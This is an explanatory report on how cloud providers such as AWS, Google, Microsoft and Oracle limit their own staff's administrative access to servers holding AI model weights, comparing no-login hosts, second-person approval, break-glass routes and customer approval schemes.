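# Removing human administrative access to cloud hosts that hold AI model weights

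## What administrative access to a cloud host is and how it reaches model weights

Administrative access to a cloud host is the ability to log in to, reconfigure or reinstall a physical server that a cloud provider rents out. The provider's employees and contractors (its operators) have traditionally held this access because someone has to keep the machines running. This access matters for AI security because many AI companies rent these servers and store their model weights on them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Amazon Web Services (AWS), one of the very large general providers known as hyperscalers, has built hosts that no employee can log in to. Operations staff probably still have full control of the machines at many GPU clouds, which are companies that mainly rent out AI processors.

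*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would target an AI company's model weights before its other assets. Rebuilding a leading model takes training data, algorithms and computing power, and the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. Running a stolen copy takes rented processors and the model's architecture, which a thief might infer from the weights. RAND put the running cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

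An insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, whether by choice, for a bribe or under threat. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, lists administrators and contractors among the insiders who could steal or sabotage models. An outsider who steals an operator's credentials gains the same powers as the operator. According to RAND, measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as them.

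### The parts of a rented AI server

NVIDIA's DGX B300 is a current example of an AI server. According to NVIDIA, it has two Intel processors, which run the operating system, and 2 terabytes of ordinary memory. It also has eight GPUs, the chips that do the model's arithmetic, each with its own 288 gigabytes of memory. Eight solid-state drives of 3.84 terabytes each hold working data, and two smaller drives hold the operating system. Eight network cards link the GPUs to those in other servers.

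Two more cards, called data processing units or DPUs, connect the server to storage and to the management network. A DPU has its own processors and runs its own software. CoreWeave, a GPU cloud, puts one in each of its servers and calls it a "computer-in-front-of-a-computer". The provider can use the DPU to control a server's network traffic without running anything on the main processors.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a separate small computer on the server board, with its own network port. An administrator can use it to see the server's screen and control its keyboard and mouse remotely. The BMC barely depends on the rest of the server. If fewer than three of the B300's twelve power supplies are working, the server will not boot, but the BMC still runs.

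This machine has 2.3 terabytes of GPU memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes up hundreds of gigabytes on disk, according to NVIDIA's *Fast Model Weight Loading*, so a single host can hold a complete copy of a very large model. Some models are bigger, and companies also spread models over many machines for speed, but an operator who controls one host may not need the others to get all the weights.

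### Virtual machines and bare metal

A provider can divide a server into virtual machines or rent it out whole as "bare metal". This choice largely determines who holds root access, meaning full control of an operating system.

Virtual machines need a hypervisor, the software that shares one computer among several guest operating systems. In the usual design, described in AWS's *Traditional virtualization primer*, most of a guest's instructions run directly on the processor. When a guest attempts a privileged operation, such as reading the processor's control registers, the hypervisor intercepts the instruction and returns a permitted result. This takes fairly little code, but guests also need disks and network interfaces. Most designs supply these through a general-purpose operating system that runs alongside the guests with special privileges. On early AWS servers, this was a version of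 Linux.

The tenant has root access inside the guest, and the provider's administrators have root access to the privileged system underneath it. The provider's access is more powerful because the host can examine the guest's memory, as *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on private AI services, points out. AWS likewise says that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system. AWS sells an alternative, but its description of the conventional design is not controversial.

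A bare-metal server has no hypervisor, and the tenant often has root on the only operating system that the main processors run. The provider still controls the components around those processors. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that on AWS bare-metal servers, a separate control card starts, stops and resets the machine through a private connection to the baseboard management controller (BMC).

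CoreWeave's arrangement is less clear. The company runs Kubernetes, a system for distributing programs over a cluster, directly on bare-metal servers. CoreWeave says that the DPU in each server handles booting over the network and enforces security policy. Whoever controls network booting can often control which operating system the machine starts. CoreWeave also includes CrowdStrike's security software by default, and such products normally run with very high privileges. Its security overview details the roles a tenant can assign to its own users but does not state which CoreWeave employees, if any, can become root on a server.

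Providers have a good reason to keep control of firmware, the low-level software stored on a server's components. Firmware survives a reinstallation of the operating system, so a hostile tenant who could rewrite it might leave malicious code that affects the next tenant. Guo and Tomlinson warn that bare-metal rental makes such attacks feasible. AWS fits a chip that stops the main processors from updating firmware while a tenant has the whole machine. Protecting tenants from each other therefore requires the provider to keep some control over the hardware, and the dispute is over how much of that control an individual employee should be able to use.

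### Where the weights are in plain form

Weights that are not in use normally sit encrypted in a storage service. To start a model, software on the host fetches them. NVIDIA describes the basic route as storage to main memory to GPU memory, often with the weights saved to the local disk first when they come from cloud storage. Microsoft (2026) describes a default loader that downloads the full model from Azure storage to the local disk and then reads it into GPU memory. A newer loader skips the disk but still passes the weights through main memory. NVIDIA's ModelExpress avoids both by copying weights over the network from the GPUs of a server that already holds them into the GPUs of the next.

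The weights are unreadable without a key while they are in the storage service, and also on the network if the connection is encrypted. Encrypting the local disk protects them if someone steals the drive. It does much less against someone with root on the running machine, because the system decrypts whatever an authorised program reads and root can usually read the same files. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the storage keys exist unencrypted only inside the protected memory of separate cards, where neither operators nor customers' programs can reach them. This protects the keys, but the tenant's software must still receive decrypted data.

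The weights are ordinarily unencrypted in both main memory and GPU memory. They may pass through main memory quickly. In NVIDIA's tests, the fastest loader brought a small 15-gigabyte model from cloud storage into GPU memory in under five seconds. The weights then stay in GPU memory for as long as the model is serving requests, which could be weeks. They may also remain after the job ends, since Guo and Tomlinson note that a GPU can expose remnants of one tenant's data to the next if its memory isn't properly cleared.

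Training creates more copies of the weights. A long training run saves checkpoints at intervals so that a failure does not destroy weeks of work, and each checkpoint contains the weights at that point. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) calls a checkpoint a portable copy of the model and recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system. An operator who can read checkpoints in unencrypted form can obtain the weights without accessing a GPU.

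*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, explains why weights are not kept encrypted while a model runs. Running a model consists largely of multiplying its weights by its inputs, and the hardware needs the actual values to do that. Homomorphic encryption allows computation directly on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for AI at the necessary scale and speed. Some component therefore has to hold decrypted weights whenever the model is in use, even if the stored weights are strongly encrypted and the keys are well protected.

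The AI company Cohere says in its *Security Model* that an infrastructure provider can read anything in host memory unless the tenant uses confidential computing, meaning hardware that encrypts and isolates a workload's memory. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* adds that the protection has to extend to the GPU, since the weights end up there.

### What operators can do

"Access" covers several quite different powers, and a provider can remove one while leaving the others in place.

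| Kind of access | What it reaches |
| --- | --- |
| Interactive shell | An operator who can type arbitrary commands as root can read files and memory on the host, alter running programs and send data elsewhere. |
| Maintenance commands | An operator can do only what the fixed set of commands allows, such as restarting a server or collecting its health readings. |
| BMC | An operator can switch the machine off, change how it boots and replace its firmware, all without an account on the host's operating system. |
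| Control over software updates | Whoever can write and release host software can change the behaviour of every machine that installs it. |
| Physical access | A technician at the rack can remove drives, attach devices and swap components, though an encrypted drive is of little use without its key. |

The safety of maintenance commands depends on which commands exist. AWS says that none of the commands available to its operators gives access to customer data on the server. That depends on how each command is designed, and another provider's commands could allow much more access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic draw attention to the control plane, the administrative interfaces through which a provider can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a customer's services, including their security policies. Duplication is the worrying capability because an operator who can order a copy of a virtual machine's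 disk, and can also arrange to open the copy, can obtain the weights on it without anybody logging in to the host.

An account on a management system can often reach a whole fleet of servers, while a shell on one server exposes only what that server holds. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise of BMCs or of the software that manages firmware can cascade across a cluster. Updates can also spread across a fleet while tenants are using it. AWS, for example, replaces its entire hypervisor while customers' virtual machines keep running. AWS presents this as a security benefit because fixes arrive quickly, and it accepts only cryptographically signed code. However, the people who control the signing process have a way to get code onto machines that they could never log in to.

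### When an operator may use access

Providers also differ in the conditions they attach to these powers. Under standing access, an operator's account has its privileges all the time, even when there is no work to do. This helps an operator who has to fix a problem in the middle of the night, but it also means that an attacker who steals the operator's password can use those privileges at any time.

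Just-in-time access replaces permanent administrative privileges with temporary ones. An operator requests access to a particular machine for a particular task, and the system grants it for perhaps an hour. This makes a stolen account less useful, because the thief has to make a request that somebody may notice. However, an operator who wants to steal weights can wait until a genuine repair gives them a reason to request access.

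Multi-party authorization addresses that case more directly. Software blocks a sensitive action until at least one other person approves it, so a dishonest operator needs an accomplice or a colleague who approves without looking closely. RAND lists it among the controls on sensitive interactions with weights at the security level meant to stop insiders. RAND was writing for AI companies, and the experts it interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to reduce the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. When a cloud provider with a large operations staff hosts the weights, the same question applies to its employees as well as its tenant's.

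Break-glass access lets an operator bypass the normal restrictions when the approval system is broken or an outage cannot wait. The system records the event for later review, which may catch a thief but cannot undo the theft. All these rules govern when a session begins and who must approve it. Once an operator has an unrestricted root shell, they can read the weights in memory as easily as they could with standing access, unless something else on the host protects the weights.

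### The four positions

Some, including AWS, think a provider should build hosts that its staff can't log in to, where they can run only a fixed set of maintenance commands. Others accept that people will sometimes have to log in, but would require a second person's approval each time. Defenders of the traditional arrangement would leave root and BMC access with the operations staff, arguing that large GPU clusters break constantly and skilled people need to get at them fast. A fourth group distrusts the host altogether and would encrypt the tenant's memory in hardware, so that an operator with root can't read it. A provider could combine some of these approaches, for instance by encrypting memory on a host that also has no login.

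People disagree about whether repairs require administrators to log in. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, but this doesn't mean that a person has to log in each time, and the case for letting administrators log in depends heavily on whether one does. People also disagree about what happens to an insider's power once the logins are removed. It may shrink, or it may pass to the people who write host software, sign updates or handle the hardware. These people could be fewer and easier to watch, but their mistakes and crimes would have wider effects. Other disagreements are about how much risk remains under each arrangement and whether a second approver is a real obstacle or a formality.

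A tenant cannot inspect a cloud provider's operations in person. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that outsiders can find it difficult to verify restrictions on operator access, and they note that AWS had a third party examine its own restrictions. The value of every promise a provider makes about its staff depends partly on how much a tenant should rely on such a review, or on a signed report from the hardware about the software it is running.

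## The case for hosts that no operator can log in to

Root access still exists under even the strictest provider rules, so somebody has to judge each request correctly and the approval software has to work every time. If a host has no login, a dishonest operator has no session in which to copy model weights. An outsider who steals the operator's password can run only the maintenance commands available to that operator.

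Removing the login also helps against coercion, which approval rules handle badly. If a criminal group threatened an operator's family to get the weights, a colleague would probably still approve the operator's request for access, because the operator is a trusted employee with a genuine repair to do. On a host with no login, the operator could not copy the weights even under threat, and criminals who knew this would have less reason to threaten operators.

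Removing shell access also makes monitoring easier. When an operator has a shell, an investigator may have to work out whether the operator opened a file to fix a fault or to steal the file. When operators can run only fixed commands, investigators have much less to interpret in the log.

A provider may also lose little by giving up administrative access. Redford and Kuan (2023) reviewed AWS's design for the security consultancy NCC Group in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*. They write that a few administrators at some organisations end up with full access to many systems, often including those that control access to everything else. They argue that this kind of access would work against AWS's own interests, because its employees have no business reason to see customers' data.

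### How AWS removed the login

AWS calls its design the Nitro System. The company launched it in 2017, knowing that shutting out its own operators would make the servers harder to design and run (Liguori, *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*). AWS (2024) says that every type of server launched in EC2, its server rental service, since the beginning of 2018 runs on Nitro.

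AWS removed the privileged operating system that administrators log in to on a conventional host, and moved most of that system's work onto separate Nitro Cards inside the server. These cards have their own processors and firmware, and handle networking, storage and encryption. The main card, the Nitro Controller, is the only route between the server and AWS's management systems.

A small hypervisor remains on the main processors. It starts and stops virtual machines, divides memory between them and assigns them devices such as GPUs. It has no shell, no networking software and no general-purpose file system. AWS argues that an attacker who found a bug in it would still lack the tools to explore the machine or reach other machines.

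Some servers have a baseboard management controller (BMC), which could have undone these protections. The Nitro Security Chip therefore sits between the BMC and the main processors and can block traffic between them. The chip also stops bare-metal tenants from rewriting firmware, and the Nitro Controller controls which changes the chip allows.

The server checks its own software each time it starts. The Nitro Controller first runs code built permanently into its chip, which measures and verifies the next piece of firmware before that firmware runs. A security chip called a trusted platform module holds the keys to the later stages. If the measurements don't match, those stages stay encrypted and AWS takes the server out of service. If they do match, the Security Chip holds the main board and the BMC in reset until the Controller has verified their firmware. The Controller then loads a known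 copy of the hypervisor from a read-only drive. If an insider altered the firmware to add a login, the server should therefore never host a tenant.

Because AWS can install signed updates on running servers, tenants still have to trust the people who write and release those updates. AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* describes a process in which at least two reviewers check each change and only an automated release system can use the signing key.

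### How maintenance commands work

An operator manages a server by sending requests to its Nitro Controller. The Controller accepts only encrypted requests from authenticated senders, and each of AWS's management services can make only the kinds of request its job requires. AWS has also proved mathematically that the code reading these requests is free of memory-safety errors, which are common bugs that attackers use to take over a program.

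The server's components respond to commands but never initiate communication. Even logs leave the host only when a management system requests them. If the hypervisor or the Controller tried to open a connection, AWS would treat this as a sign of a bug or a break-in and raise an alarm. Malicious code hidden in the hypervisor would therefore have trouble sending out stolen weights unnoticed.

An operator who cannot read a host might instead try to copy a tenant's encrypted disk and attach the copy to a different machine. AWS's *Putting the pieces together* describes a process for attaching encrypted disks that makes this difficult. The disk's key is stored encrypted, and AWS's key management service decrypts it only if the tenant has recently authorised this. The service then re-encrypts the key so that only one particular host can read it. An operator with a copy of the disk would therefore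 also need to impersonate the tenant.

This protects only encrypted disks. Redford and Kuan note that tenants can still choose unencrypted ones, and an AI company that saved its checkpoints to one would lose the protection.

### A repair without a login

Suppose a bare-metal AI server freezes during a training run. Based on AWS's design documents and the NCC Group review, a repair would go roughly as follows.

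1. AWS's management systems regularly ask the Nitro Controller for measurements. They show that something is wrong, and an operator takes the case.
2. The operator obtains a digital token that names them and the machines they may act on. The token expires quickly, and a quota limits how many machines the operator can affect in a given period.
3. The operator sends a reset command with the token. The host checks the operator's permission for itself before acting, and the system logs the request even if the host refuses it.
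4. The Nitro Controller resets the main board through the BMC and the Security Chip. It verifies the firmware again before it lets the processors start.
5. If the server recovers, the tenant's operating system boots and the tenant resumes work. If it doesn't, AWS can retire the machine, and the tenant restarts the job on another one from its last checkpoint.

The operator never sees files or memory contents during this repair. They cannot move the tenant's data to the replacement server, because the design rules out any command that transfers data or storage to another machine. This restriction makes recovery less convenient for the tenant but removes an obvious way to steal weights.

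A malicious operator could still reset healthy servers. Redford and Kuan compare the worst-case damage to that of a small hardware failure, because the quotas limit how many machines one operator can disrupt. An AI company might lose hours of training time, but its weights would stay secret.

The design also has no break-glass procedure. Redford and Kuan list emergency methods of bypassing security among the things that Nitro's designers deliberately excluded, along with unlogged activity and custom software for a single server. If an emergency method existed, an insider who could declare or cause an emergency could use it to get around every other restriction.

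### Debugging without access

One objection is that some faults survive a reset and don't show up clearly in the measurements the host reports. An engineer would normally log in, look at the state of the machine and try things. AWS concedes that its operators can't do this on production hardware, and that they occasionally encounter subtle problems they can't debug in place.

When this happens, the customer can ask AWS to help reproduce the problem on separate Nitro machines set aside for debugging. AWS admits that this can be less convenient, but says the restriction forces it to test its systems more thoroughly before release, since its engineers can't fix a mistake by hand afterwards. AWS also gives tenants a console connection for diagnosing boot and network problems in their own systems, which exposes nothing to AWS's staff that the tenant doesn't choose to share.

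This is a good answer for software bugs that recur under the same conditions. It is less convincing for faults confined to one GPU or faults that appear only when thousands of GPUs work together, because a small set of test machines may never show them. AWS describes the hard cases as rare but gives no figures, and its statement covers EC2 in general, not large AI clusters specifically.

Reproducing a fault could also put the weights at risk if an AI company had to run its real model on a machine that engineers can inspect. The company could often avoid this by using a model of the same size and structure with random weights. The hardware would do nearly the same work without exposing the real weights.

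### What NCC Group reviewed

AWS hired NCC Group in late 2022 to examine its claims about Nitro, and the work continued into early 2023. Redford and Kuan assessed seven claims:

- No employee has a way to log in to a host.
- No maintenance command can reach customers' content on a host.
- No employee can reach content on a server's own drives or on encrypted network disks.
- No employee can read encrypted data as it crosses the network.
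- Every use of a maintenance command requires authentication and authorisation.
- The system logs every such use.
- Hosts run only tested, signed software from an authorised release system, and no employee can install code on them directly.

They concluded that the architecture fully supports all seven and found no gaps in the design that would undermine them. They also found that operators can interact with hosts only through the maintenance commands, which no other AWS employee can use.

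Redford and Kuan's method limits what a tenant can conclude from this. They mostly interviewed AWS engineers, including the lead engineer, and read documents that AWS provided. They read the internal documents on an AWS system without taking copies, and AWS had blacked out parts of one about software releases. They did no hands-on testing and did not examine in depth how AWS had built any component. They say they cannot vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or confirm that the real system matches its design.

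The review also left out several parts of Nitro that a weight thief might attack. NCC Group did not assess the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards, their software or the physical security of the data centres, and it did not carry out a general assessment of the services that control EC2. Its conclusions apply to the system as AWS presented it at the time and give no assurance about later changes, whether AWS chooses to make them or is forced to.

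The review is therefore good evidence that AWS designed Nitro without a login, but much weaker evidence that every host in its data centres works as designed. On the seventh claim, Redford and Kuan say that AWS's procedures would stop even a malicious Nitro developer from adding unauthorised functions, and that everyone with authority has an incentive to prevent this. But such incentives offer little protection against someone who has taken a large bribe.

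### What AWS promises and which AI servers it covers

AWS has also put its claim into its contracts. In service terms updated in May 2026, AWS (2026) states that its personnel have no technical means to read, copy, extract or modify customers' content on Nitro servers in EC2 or on encrypted network disks attached to them. AWS also promises that every use of the maintenance commands requires authorisation and is logged.

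This contract gives AWS a reason not to add a login quietly, since doing so would break a written commitment to its customers, though it can't stop a thief. The clause covers only EC2 servers and the encrypted disks attached to them, and tenants often keep weights in other storage services between runs. Elsewhere in the terms, AWS withdraws any commitment that depends on its own physical security when its equipment is installed on a customer's premises.

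AWSInsider (2024) quotes AWS as saying that no AWS employee can access data that customers send to a GPU or other AI chip. AWS named the P4, P5, G5 and G6 families of GPU servers, as well as servers with its own AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia. AWS also says that every Nitro-based server in EC2 has this protection, which would include newer GPU and Trainium servers that run on Nitro.

The design gives some support to this. Nitro's hypervisor assigns each GPU to a tenant's virtual machine and contains no device drivers of its own, so the host has no administrative system from which an operator could read GPU memory. But none of the seven claims that NCC Group reviewed mentions GPUs or other AI chips, so a tenant is relying mainly on AWS's own account for the protection of weights in GPU memory.

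### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS has since added mathematical proof for part of the system. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced a new component that keeps virtual machines on the same server apart. The component is built into the Nitro hypervisor and is also responsible for isolating tenants from AWS's operators. AWS made it generally available in June 2026 on all servers with its Graviton5 processor.

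Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every case that a program's specification describes, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody thought to try. According to PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, AWS's engineers wrote the engine with verification in mind from the start. They used Isabelle/HOL, software that checks each step of a proof, to show that the engine meets its specification and keeps virtual machines isolated. InfoQ (2026) describes Graviton5 servers as the first in a major public cloud to have a formally verified barrier of this kind.

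The proof partly fills a gap in the NCC Group review, which did not assess the hypervisor. It also goes further than a design review can, because it concerns how the software itself behaves. Like any such proof, it depends on the specification being right and the hardware working as the engineers assumed. It doesn't cover physical attacks or the rest of AWS's management systems.

The proof currently adds little protection for most model weights, because the best-verified part of Nitro is missing from many of the machines where AI companies would most want it. Graviton5 is a general-purpose processor, and the June 2026 release would not cover a GPU server with Intel processors, such as the NVIDIA DGX B300. The proof doesn't apply to bare-metal servers either, because the engine is part of the hypervisor, which those servers lack.

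### Extending the idea to AI services

Nitro stops the cloud provider's staff from logging in to the hosts that run a tenant's systems, but the tenant's staff can still log in to the systems they rent. This matters for services that run AI models for customers, because the service's operator controls the software that handles the customers' data. Apple and AWS have each tried to remove the service operator's login as well.

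Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the system of the same name, which handles AI requests that Apple devices send to the cloud. Apple requires that the system contain no privileged interface through which the staff who keep it running could bypass its privacy protections. Apple argues that debugging makes promises about a system hard to trust. It gives the example of a load balancer that decrypts the traffic it distributes among servers. While an engineer is debugging that machine, it is very difficult to know what it might do with users' data.

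Gruber (2024) quotes Apple's account of how it applied the rule. Apple left out remote shells and interactive debugging, and its servers accept only signed code, which prevents anyone from adding these tools later. The servers also cannot enter Developer Mode, a setting that would loosen their restrictions. Apple still collects performance measurements and error logs, but it requires the tools that collect them to preserve users' privacy. Apple therefore answers the debugging objection much as AWS does, by having engineers decide in advance what a server will report.

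Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an assessment by an outside security firm, judged Apple's design far better than many existing ones, though it also found flaws. Removing the login isn't sufficient, because an attacker can run code on a server without having an account there. The firm has built attacks that hide malicious code in a model file in the common pickle format, and the code runs when a server loads the model. One version replaces the model's weights as they load. The company running the server therefore also has to control which files it accepts.

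Apple's Private Cloud Compute shows that a large company is willing to run an AI service without giving its engineers a shell. However, Apple has an easier job than a cloud provider because it controls both the servers and the software on them, whereas a cloud provider's tenants bring their own software and often need administrative access to it. Apple also designed the system to protect users' requests, which is a somewhat different goal from keeping model weights secret.

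AWS's equivalent is Mantle, the software that runs models for Amazon Bedrock, a service offering models from several AI companies. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* says that the design eliminates any technical means for AWS operators to access customers' data. Nitro alone could not guarantee this. Nobody could log in to the hosts, but AWS writes and runs the Bedrock software, so it could in principle have given its employees a login to the virtual machines that process customers' requests on those hosts.

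Mantle already serves commercially important models. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude Desktop on 3P with Amazon Bedrock Mantle* explains how businesses can use its Claude models through Mantle, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands support for Service Quotas* (2026) says that Mantle also accepts requests in OpenAI's formats. AWS describes the protection in terms of customers' data, which for most Bedrock users means their requests and the answers they receive. Operators who can't log in to read those requests should also be unable to log in to copy the weights. A company that supplies models to Bedrock would still want a written promise that covers its weights, because they are worth far more to a thief than most individual requests.

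## The case for allowing access only with a second person's approval

AWS concedes that its engineers occasionally encounter faults they can't debug on a host that nobody can log in to. In a paper on how it protects its own systems, Google (2024) says that removing access completely might not be viable, because the engineers responsible for a service must be able to step in to keep it running. Google instead tries to make sure that nobody acts alone or unseen.

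Google has some experience of trying to do without logins. Its engineers used to manage machines over SSH, the standard tool for opening a shell on a remote Linux computer. After Google built Borg, which distributes programs across its machines, most staff no longer needed to work directly on individual machines. Google still kept shell access because engineers sometimes needed it for debugging, it was a good way to teach people how the layers of the system fit together, and a disaster might stop the higher-level tools from working. Such a disaster is hard to plan for, since a fixed set of maintenance commands is useful only while the software that carries them out still runs.

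### Zero Touch Prod

*Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a conference talk by two Google engineers, describes Google's policy of the same name for live systems ("prod" is short for production). Under this policy, every change must come from automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through a break-glass route that leaves an audit trail. A software check might refuse to stop a service that still has users, or prevent several systems from rebooting a large part of the fleet at once.

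The talk was mostly about accidents. In one example, an engineer means to shut down a service in an idle cluster but mistypes the cluster's name. In another, a hastily written script that should delete old data from a few servers deletes it from all of them. Czapiński and Wolafka also considered malicious engineers and stolen credentials, and proposed much the same controls for them, since a rule against acting alone can stop both mistakes and attacks.

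A simple calculation shows why careful hiring isn't enough. Suppose each service needs 14 engineers to keep someone on call, and each engineer has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. The chance of at least one such outage is 1 − 0.999^14, or about 1.4%, for a single team. With 100 services and 1,400 engineers, it is 1 − 0.999^1400, or about 75%. The 0.1% is only illustrative, and the formula treats the engineers' mistakes as independent. By the same reasoning, a provider with 1,000 operators who can each act alone is much more exposed to bribery than a provider with ten, even if the individual operators are equally honest.

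Czapiński and Wolafka also reported Google's estimate that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or reduced about 13% of outages, with savings well above the cost of adopting it. Google set criteria for the kinds of outage the policy could have affected, applied them to a sample of the company's written outage reviews, and extrapolated to the rest. The slides describe the figure as 13% of the outages "in scope", while Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* gives it as a share of all the outages Google evaluated, which could be a larger group.

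The estimate provides little evidence about theft. It also covers the benefit of the whole policy, and automation and software checks may account for more of that benefit than second approvals do. Still, it is evidence that restricting administrators doesn't have to make a service less reliable.

### One command through a safe proxy

A safe proxy is a program that stands between engineers and servers and runs commands for the engineers. Google's book gives the example of an engineer who wants to stop a job running on Borg.

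1. The engineer types the usual command on their own workstation, with a prefix that sends it to the proxy.
2. The proxy checks its policy, which says who may run which tools. In this example, any member of an administrators' group may ask to run the Borg tool.
3. The policy also marks the command as sensitive, so the proxy waits for approval from someone in a separate group of lead administrators. In the version that Czapiński and Wolafka describe, an approval service notifies the people who are able to approve.
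4. If one of them agrees, the proxy runs the command and sends the output back to the engineer.
5. The proxy logs the request and the checks it performed, so an investigator can later see who ran what.

Google configured the servers to refuse administrative commands that don't come through the proxy, except in an emergency. Policies can allow harmless commands without approval, such as one that lists how much memory a program is using, so that approvers don't have to review many trivial requests.

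A proxy can also limit how much an engineer does in a given time. Czapiński and Wolafka recommend this to stop anyone from copying users' data in bulk. Such a limit would suit model weights well, because a full copy of a large model is so big.

Google acknowledges that its proxies have drawbacks. They cost money to maintain, and engineers used to connecting directly may resent them. If a proxy fails, it can lock out the people who need to fix things, so Google runs several copies. A mistake in the policy could grant too much access. An attacker might also take over the proxy, which is why it acts only with the permissions of the engineer who made the request.

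### What remains of shell access at Google

Most Google staff can no longer open a shell on a production machine. Teams whose work is predictable use narrow interfaces with a few commands, which Google prefers because they are the safest and easiest to audit. Teams that can't predict what they will need go through a safe proxy run by a security team. In an unexpected failure, they can run unplanned commands if an authorised colleague approves them. A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure can still open a real shell, but only with someone else's approval.

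Google also uses just-in-time access. Each grant needs a business reason and a colleague's approval, and usually lasts less than a day. Google says that grants for its most sensitive roles are extremely rare, and that someone examines each one afterwards to see whether a new command could remove the need for another.

Google requires a second person, even in an emergency, for the services on which all its products depend, such as those that manage identities. The only exception is when a fault locks everyone out. An engineer may then open a shell alone, using keys that Google stores offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and Google records the whole session. Google's system therefore has a break-glass route that one person can use alone, which Nitro does not.

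Google says that many of its services have its strictest controls, including its Cloud SQL database and Borg itself, but that others need more time. Its examples don't include the service that rents out GPU servers, so an AI company would need to ask which controls apply to the hosts that hold its weights.

Google (2025) says its rules bar any employee from accessing customers' data without another person's approval. Customers can also sign up for Access Approval, which requires their own consent for certain services. During an outage, however, Google's engineers can access the data without waiting for the customer. Google logs and audits this access.

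### Break-glass access in practice

A break-glass route has to work even when the approval system fails. Czapiński and Wolafka suggest that if the approval service is down, an engineer should first turn to the team that runs it. If that doesn't work, the engineer can ask to act alone and give a written justification, which should probably alert security staff. If the proxy is down, the engineer can request temporary membership of a group with direct access.

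*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book, recommends giving break-glass access only to the team responsible for keeping a service running. For some systems, it also recommends restricting that access to particular rooms with extra physical security. Teams should test break-glass access regularly and monitor every use, according to the chapter.

The main worry about emergency ("break-glass") access is that people get used to it. If it is quicker than the normal route, engineers will be tempted to treat ordinary work as an emergency. Some Google teams therefore review the past week's break-glass events together at a regular meeting. A colleague may notice that someone keeps using emergency access to reach a system they don't need, and the team can see which safe commands are missing.

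Smaller companies can do some of this too. *Humans who can RPC* (2022) describes similar rules at Monzo, a British bank whose software consists of about 2,000 small services. For some commands, an engineer who works on a service needs approval from another engineer who works on it. Most engineers can't run the most restricted commands, but on-call security engineers can run them during an incident with a second person's approval.

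A GPU cloud would have to do more than Monzo, because it must also control access to hardware and firmware made by other companies. Google says a proxy can sit in front of closed third-party systems. A GPU cloud could perhaps use one to control who sends commands to its baseboard management controllers (BMCs), as long as nobody could reach the controllers another way.

### Microsoft's Customer Lockbox

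Microsoft's engineers have no standing access to customers' content and no permanent privileges on live systems, according to Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview*. Engineers who pass screening and training get an account that lets them request access. They make each request through an internal tool called Lockbox, which automatically rejects anything outside their role. If a reviewer approves, the engineer gets only the privileges the task requires, for a set time.

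Customer Lockbox is an optional extra step that makes the customer the final approver. Microsoft says it applies when a support engineer can't solve a problem with ordinary tools and needs direct access to a customer's data. The customer's approvers receive an email, review the request and its support ticket, and approve or refuse. If they don't respond within four days, the request expires and the engineer gets no access.

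Topedia's *New admin role in Microsoft Entra* (2026) reports that 42 Azure services support Customer Lockbox requests. They include virtual machines, storage, Microsoft's Kubernetes service and its OpenAI service, so Customer Lockbox covers the main places where an AI company would keep weights on Azure. However, the customer needs a suitable support plan, and one of its administrators must enable Customer Lockbox for the whole organisation (Miller, *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft*, 2026).

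Microsoft also lists cases in which it doesn't ask the customer. These include emergencies such as a major outage, legal demands for data, and times when an engineer troubleshooting the platform sees customers' data by accident. In Microsoft's example of such an accident, an engineer records network traffic to diagnose a fault and captures some customer data. Microsoft says these accidents rarely expose much.

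This last exclusion could be a serious gap for model weights. An engineer who wants to repair a host is not asking for customer data, so the tenant might never receive a request. But if the repair involved a root shell, the engineer might be able to read the weights in the host's memory. In its description of Customer Lockbox, Microsoft doesn't explain which host repairs count as access to customer data. If a repair doesn't count, the tenant depends on Microsoft's internal approval, and Microsoft says only that an Azure request "might" need an internal approver, depending on the rule that applies.

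### Oracle's Operator Access Control

Oracle gives customers finer control, but over far fewer products. Oracle's *Operator Access Control* (2026) lists its Exadata database systems on servers dedicated to one customer, the dedicated version of its Autonomous Database, and Compute Cloud@Customer, which Oracle installs on the customer's premises. The list doesn't include the GPU servers that Oracle rents out from its own data centres. The service is still a useful example of how a provider could let tenants control administrative access.

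By default, Oracle's staff have no shell accounts on the controlled machines. An operator who needs to get in requests one of several levels of access. If the customer approves, the software creates a temporary account, opens a network path to the machine and records the operator's commands and keystrokes. The customer can end the session at any time, which also stops any programs the operator has started.

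Oracle defines five levels for Exadata infrastructure:

| Level | What the operator can do |
| --- | --- |
| Control servers only | Diagnose, update and restart the servers that connect equipment on the customer's premises to Oracle's cloud. |
| Diagnostics | Read logs and run diagnostic commands. |
| Maintenance with restart | Carry out maintenance and restart the system. |
| Virtual machine control | Shut down and reconfigure the customer's virtual machines, and potentially read their files through their disks. |
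| Full access | Become root on every system outside the customer's virtual machines, and use the server's management controller. |

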